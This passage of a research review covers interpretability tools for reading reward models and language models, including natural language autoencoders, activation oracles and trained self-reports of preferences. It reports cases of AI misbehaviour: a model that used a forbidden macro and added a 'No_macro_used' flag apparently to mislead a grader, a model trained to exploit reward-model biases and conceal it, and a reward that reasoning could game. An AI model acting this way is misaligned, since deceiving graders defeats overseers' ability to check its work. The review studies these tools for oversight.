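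The problem was that cutting off the reasoning itself affects the model's decisions. Without any reasoning, the starting model, Qwen3-8B, speaks almost every time, including at 99% of the moments when it should stay silent. Interrupting its reasoning also makes it more likely to speak. When Mendi and Bent replaced the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. A model that stayed silent after full reasoning and spoke after interrupted reasoning could therefore earn the bonus whatever its reasoning contained, because its decisions only had to depend on some reasoning being present.

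The content did matter a little. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler alone did. Mendi and Bent recommend using filler as a control in future rewards. For a judge, the control could be to replace the critique with one that favours the other answer and is equally long and fluent.

Mendi and Bent also found that, after training, the assistant's stated reasons for speaking matched the correct category more often, but their tests showed no improvement in faithfulness. The match rate rose from 38% to 43% with the accuracy reward and to 47% with the faithfulness reward. They conclude that closer agreement with correct reasons should not count as evidence of faithfulness. The rise in consistency from 0.25 to 0.37 in the Qwen experiment could also have happened without any improvement in faithfulness.

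### Training models to report known preferences

It is hard to train a model to give its real reasons when nobody knows what they are. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by choosing the reasons themselves. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. "Macbeth", for instance, was choosing a flat. Each character gave random weights $\omega_i$, from −100 to 100, to five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height, and chose the option $o$ with the highest total:

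$$\max_{o \in \{a,b\}} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data included only the choices, not the weights behind them, and the models learned to choose in much the same way. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

The reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Models that had not been trained on the choices could not guess these weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense does not explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below 0.80, the highest that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of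 people. GPT-4o's reports now accounted for about 55% of the variance in its actual weights, up from about 29%.

The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had installed. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their own idea of what each character would want, such as which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This matters for reward models because developers most need to know about the preferences they did not intend to create.

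A developer could train copies of a judge to favour length, confidence or citations by known amounts, teach some of the copies to report those amounts, and then ask them about the judge's original preferences. Under this method, an honest admission of favouring length would score highly, but it would score nothing if the judge's reasons were compared with people's.

It is uncertain how far such training would reduce rationalisation in a judge. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were examining their own processing, and learning to choose in a certain way may simply have made them more likely to describe themselves that way. The models also reported only how much weight they gave each attribute in general. A developer could learn from this that length matters to a judge, but not whether it determined a particular verdict. The questions named every attribute in advance,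 so a judge trained like this might still not report a bias that nobody had thought to ask about.

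## Reading text out of a model's activations

To look for biases that nobody has thought to ask about, researchers can train another model to describe a judge's activations in words.

Reading text out of activations comes closest to the 2018 remark that developers would probably have to train for a match between a reward model's representations and short expressions in natural language. The methods below train a translator between the model's vectors and text, leaving the model itself unchanged. They are therefore relevant to whether people can read a reward model, but not to whether language would make it generalise better.

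### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the main method at Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder's verbaliser and reconstructor, which turn an activation into a description and back, both start as copies of the target, the language model that people want to understand. The target's own weights stay fixed. The verbaliser receives the activation in a prompt, in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and the reconstructor sees only the description. Training reduces the squared distance between the reconstructed vector and the original activation:

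$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbaliser's description of it, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning whose reward is the negative squared distance.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

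$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are equally common. Their average is (0, 0), so guessing the average gives a squared error of 1 every time. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for (1, 0), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If the squared error is also 0.4 for the other three, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6.

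Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts cut off at a random point and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

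The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE went up. The warm start gives the verbaliser a readable style, and a penalty discourages it from drifting away from that style. But because of the warm start, the descriptions begin as another model's guesses about what the target might be thinking. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

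### What reconstruction checks

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true either. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "a text about kings" whenever the target processed a recipe and "a text about ships" whenever it processed a weather report. The reconstructor would learn to turn "kings" into the recipe activation, and the reconstruction could be perfect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this its main objection. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text could still describe it wrongly.

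Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Little of the information therefore seems to be carried by exact word choice, such as using "clear" for long answers and "lucid" for short ones. However, this test cannot detect a code made of false claims. If "a text about kings" stood for a recipe, the paraphrase "this passage concerns a monarch" would identify the recipe just as well.

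Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, showed that this is a practical problem. They trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and a fifth of the data. They warm-started one of them on false statements written by Claude, such as a claim that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After the main training, 99.3% of this autoencoder's claims about the text were still implausible, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start. The normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

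Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and that part of the description matters most for reconstruction. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a way the reconstructor could learn to decode.

In another experiment, every description Claude wrote for the warm start ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." This sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the main training, presumably because it took up limited space without helping to identify anything. Reconstruction seems good at removing text that carries no information, but it has no similar way to remove text that is informative and false.

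### How many of the claims are false

The false claims, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations, are usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that was not in the passage. According to figures Zhang and Turner quote from the Anthropic study, claims in the descriptions from Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a claim more if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

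They also removed claims one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to check a single claim this way. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing steadily declined.

An independent study, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), found a worse trend on open models. When the researchers retrained autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic released. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

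| Target model | Anthropic's release | Retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

These percentages overstate how much is false, since a claim the text doesn't support can still be true. Still, many claims were plainly wrong. One source text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was revealing someone's real name, but it gave three different names, all wrong.

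Descriptions like this one can still be useful. A language model that saw only the descriptions from Anthropic's releases could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Although the descriptions became less accurate during training, they also became more informative. Lek and colleagues found that they got better at distinguishing closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book".

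The two groups' trends may differ because they used different models and different judges. Zhang and Turner's results agree with those of Lek and colleagues, but both groups worked with much smaller models than Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't repeat the Anthropic experiment because they have no access to Claude's activations.

Lek and colleagues also identified some information that reconstruction does not reward. In the toy example with four activations, a description that meant "horizontal" would correctly rule out (0, 1) and (0, −1). But the remaining two point in opposite directions, so their average is zero. Whatever vector of length 1 the reconstructor outputs, its expected squared error is 2, the same as with no description at all. The general formula for the lowest possible error is

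$$2 - 2\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]\rVert$$

so a description earns nothing for narrowing down the possibilities unless it changes the length of their average. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. The word "horizontal" then helps, because the noisy copy can suggest which of the two horizontal vectors is right. Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims on all three models, but they were still a clear majority.

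*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested rewarding accuracy directly. When a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A description of a specific Korean-language event, for instance, became "academic event or presentation announcement". Using the same kind of reward for only the last 50 of 550 training steps made the claims substantially more accurate, with only a small increase in vagueness. However, the judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. Claims about the model's internal state, which an overseer most needs to check, were neither rewarded nor penalised.

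### Changing behaviour by editing the description

Researchers can test claims about a model's internal state by intervening. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a reward rule that favoured even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations mentioned it.

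The researchers then edited these descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

Adding a scaled $\Delta$ to the activation at one token of the prompt made odd answers much more common, and worked better than adding a random vector. The result is promising, but the setup is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

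Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which $\Delta$ carries the content of the edit and the model reacts as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The activation would then affect the answer without necessarily being a belief. This distinction matters less for a reward model, because a developer mainly wants to know what changes the score.

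A more serious limitation is that the experiment tests the reconstructor more than the verbaliser. Adding a vector that means "even numbers are penalised" could change the answer even if the original description misstated what the model represented.

A similar experiment used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese. The edit worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

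They also tried replacing the whole activation with the vector reconstructed from the edited text, which makes the description a language bottleneck at that point. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed the rhyme of the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A description of one layer at one token may therefore miss much of what determines the output.

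### Findings from safety audits

Anthropic has used these autoencoders to examine models before release. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its written output did not mention a grader, but descriptions of its activations mentioned one and described the variable as a way to mislead the grader. If these descriptions are right, someone reading only the output would have missed why the model added the variable. The researchers followed up with the odd-number experiment on Opus 4.6, which makes this kind of reasoning more credible but does not confirm what Mythos Preview was doing.

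Other methods gave firmer support to two findings about Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another test, a calculator was rigged to return 492, but the model gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and this was supported by attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features affect an output.

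Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a version of Haiku 3.5, a language model rather than a reward model. Researchers had trained it on fictional research about the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models score such recipes higher. An auditing agent with an autoencoder but no access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

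That is an improvement, though most attempts still failed. The descriptions also varied with the layer the autoencoder was trained on. Training just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model biases, while training two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions that mentioned specific biases but not the idea that connected them.

### Asking questions about activations

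An autoencoder produces descriptions that help reconstruct the activations, and these may not tell a developer what they want to know. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Training these models requires questions with known answers. For instance, a researcher can take activations from a conversation in which a user tells an assistant to build its next reply around a paradox in quantum mechanics, and train the oracle to answer how the assistant is engaging the user.

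This rewards the oracle directly for correct answers, but only on subjects where researchers already know the answer. A developer looking for an unknown bias in a reward model would have to hope that the training carried over. The question can also prompt the oracle to make up an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could raise or lower scores by 10%. When they asked one why an assistant had given its answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names. An autoencoder isn't given a question that could prompt such a story, which is an advantage when nobody knows what to look for.

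A correct answer may come from the model that reads the activations rather than from the target model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested a question-answering method of this kind on facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 64% correct. The same model averaged 64% when it received the original text and the question but no activations. In further experiments, the model that read the activations often answered from its own knowledge when the target lacked the information. Li and colleagues did not test autoencoders, but the problem could affect them too. A verbaliser that recognised a long, well-sourced answer in a reward model's activations might write "accurate and well supported" because it has learned what people value, regardless of what the reward model was scoring.

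### Predicting what a change would do

The descriptions sometimes reveal things a model can't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B guessed a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. Its guesses were more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

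Detecting what caused an answer is harder. In the same paper, Qwen received 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the description whether the square had caused the mistake. Scores improved early in training, but neither more training nor changes to the method raised them further. This may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

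Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum and gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the names had misled the model. The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an agent to predict, from the transcript and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change the behaviour.

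Agents that could also use an autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder (which splits an activation into labelled features) did no better than agents with only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predicting model. The tools influenced predictions, but they misled the agents often enough to cancel out the benefit. The autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

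This is the most important negative result for reward models, because most of the researchers work at Anthropic and would presumably have welcomed a benefit, and because overseers need this kind of prediction. If a description mentions both length and a high score, a developer still can't tell from it whether a shorter answer would score lower.

### How to test this on a reward model

All these studies targeted language models that write text, not reward models. A scalar reward model would in some ways be an easier target. Its output is a single number, so researchers can measure the effect of an edit exactly instead of sampling dozens of answers. It also computes the score from one activation, so one description per answer might be enough. This would save compute, since an autoencoder generates around 500 tokens for each activation.

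A high FVE would not be enough, however. The last layer computes the score as $w^\top h$, where $w$ is a fixed weight vector, so the score depends on a single direction among thousands. In the toy example, if $w$ is (0, 1), the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both score 0, but their reconstructions, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6), score 0.6 and −0.6. Two equally good answers would now appear very different. In a real model, if the direction of $w$ accounted for 1% of the variance, a description could reach an FVE of 0.8 while omitting everything that determined the score. The first check should therefore be whether the reconstructed activation, rescaled to the original's length, gives the same score as the original.

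The next step would be to test the tool on reward models with a known, planted preference. Lin and Chanin host open versions of the tool for Gemma and Llama models, and their *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls for evaluations that are hard to game. A planted preference would suit this well. Developers could train two reward models on the same answers, with labels that favour accuracy for one and length for the other. A reader would then see only the descriptions and try to identify which reward model they came from. Descriptions that only summarised the answers, or guessed what people would like about them, would not help the reader tell the two models apart.

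If the descriptions Claude writes for the warm start list what makes an answer good, the autoencoder begins with plausible reasons that may have nothing to do with the score, which is close to training it to rationalise. To test for this, developers could run two warm starts, one with descriptions that emphasise accuracy and one with descriptions that emphasise length. If the final descriptions still differed in the same way, they would reflect the warm start and not the reward model.

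Finally, the descriptions should help people predict scores. For the two answers about the Suez Canal, one reader would use the descriptions to predict how each score changes when someone swaps the dates or the lengths. A second reader would try to predict the same changes from the answers alone. If the first reader did no better, the descriptions would have failed the same test as in the study by Karvonen and colleagues, however convincing they were.
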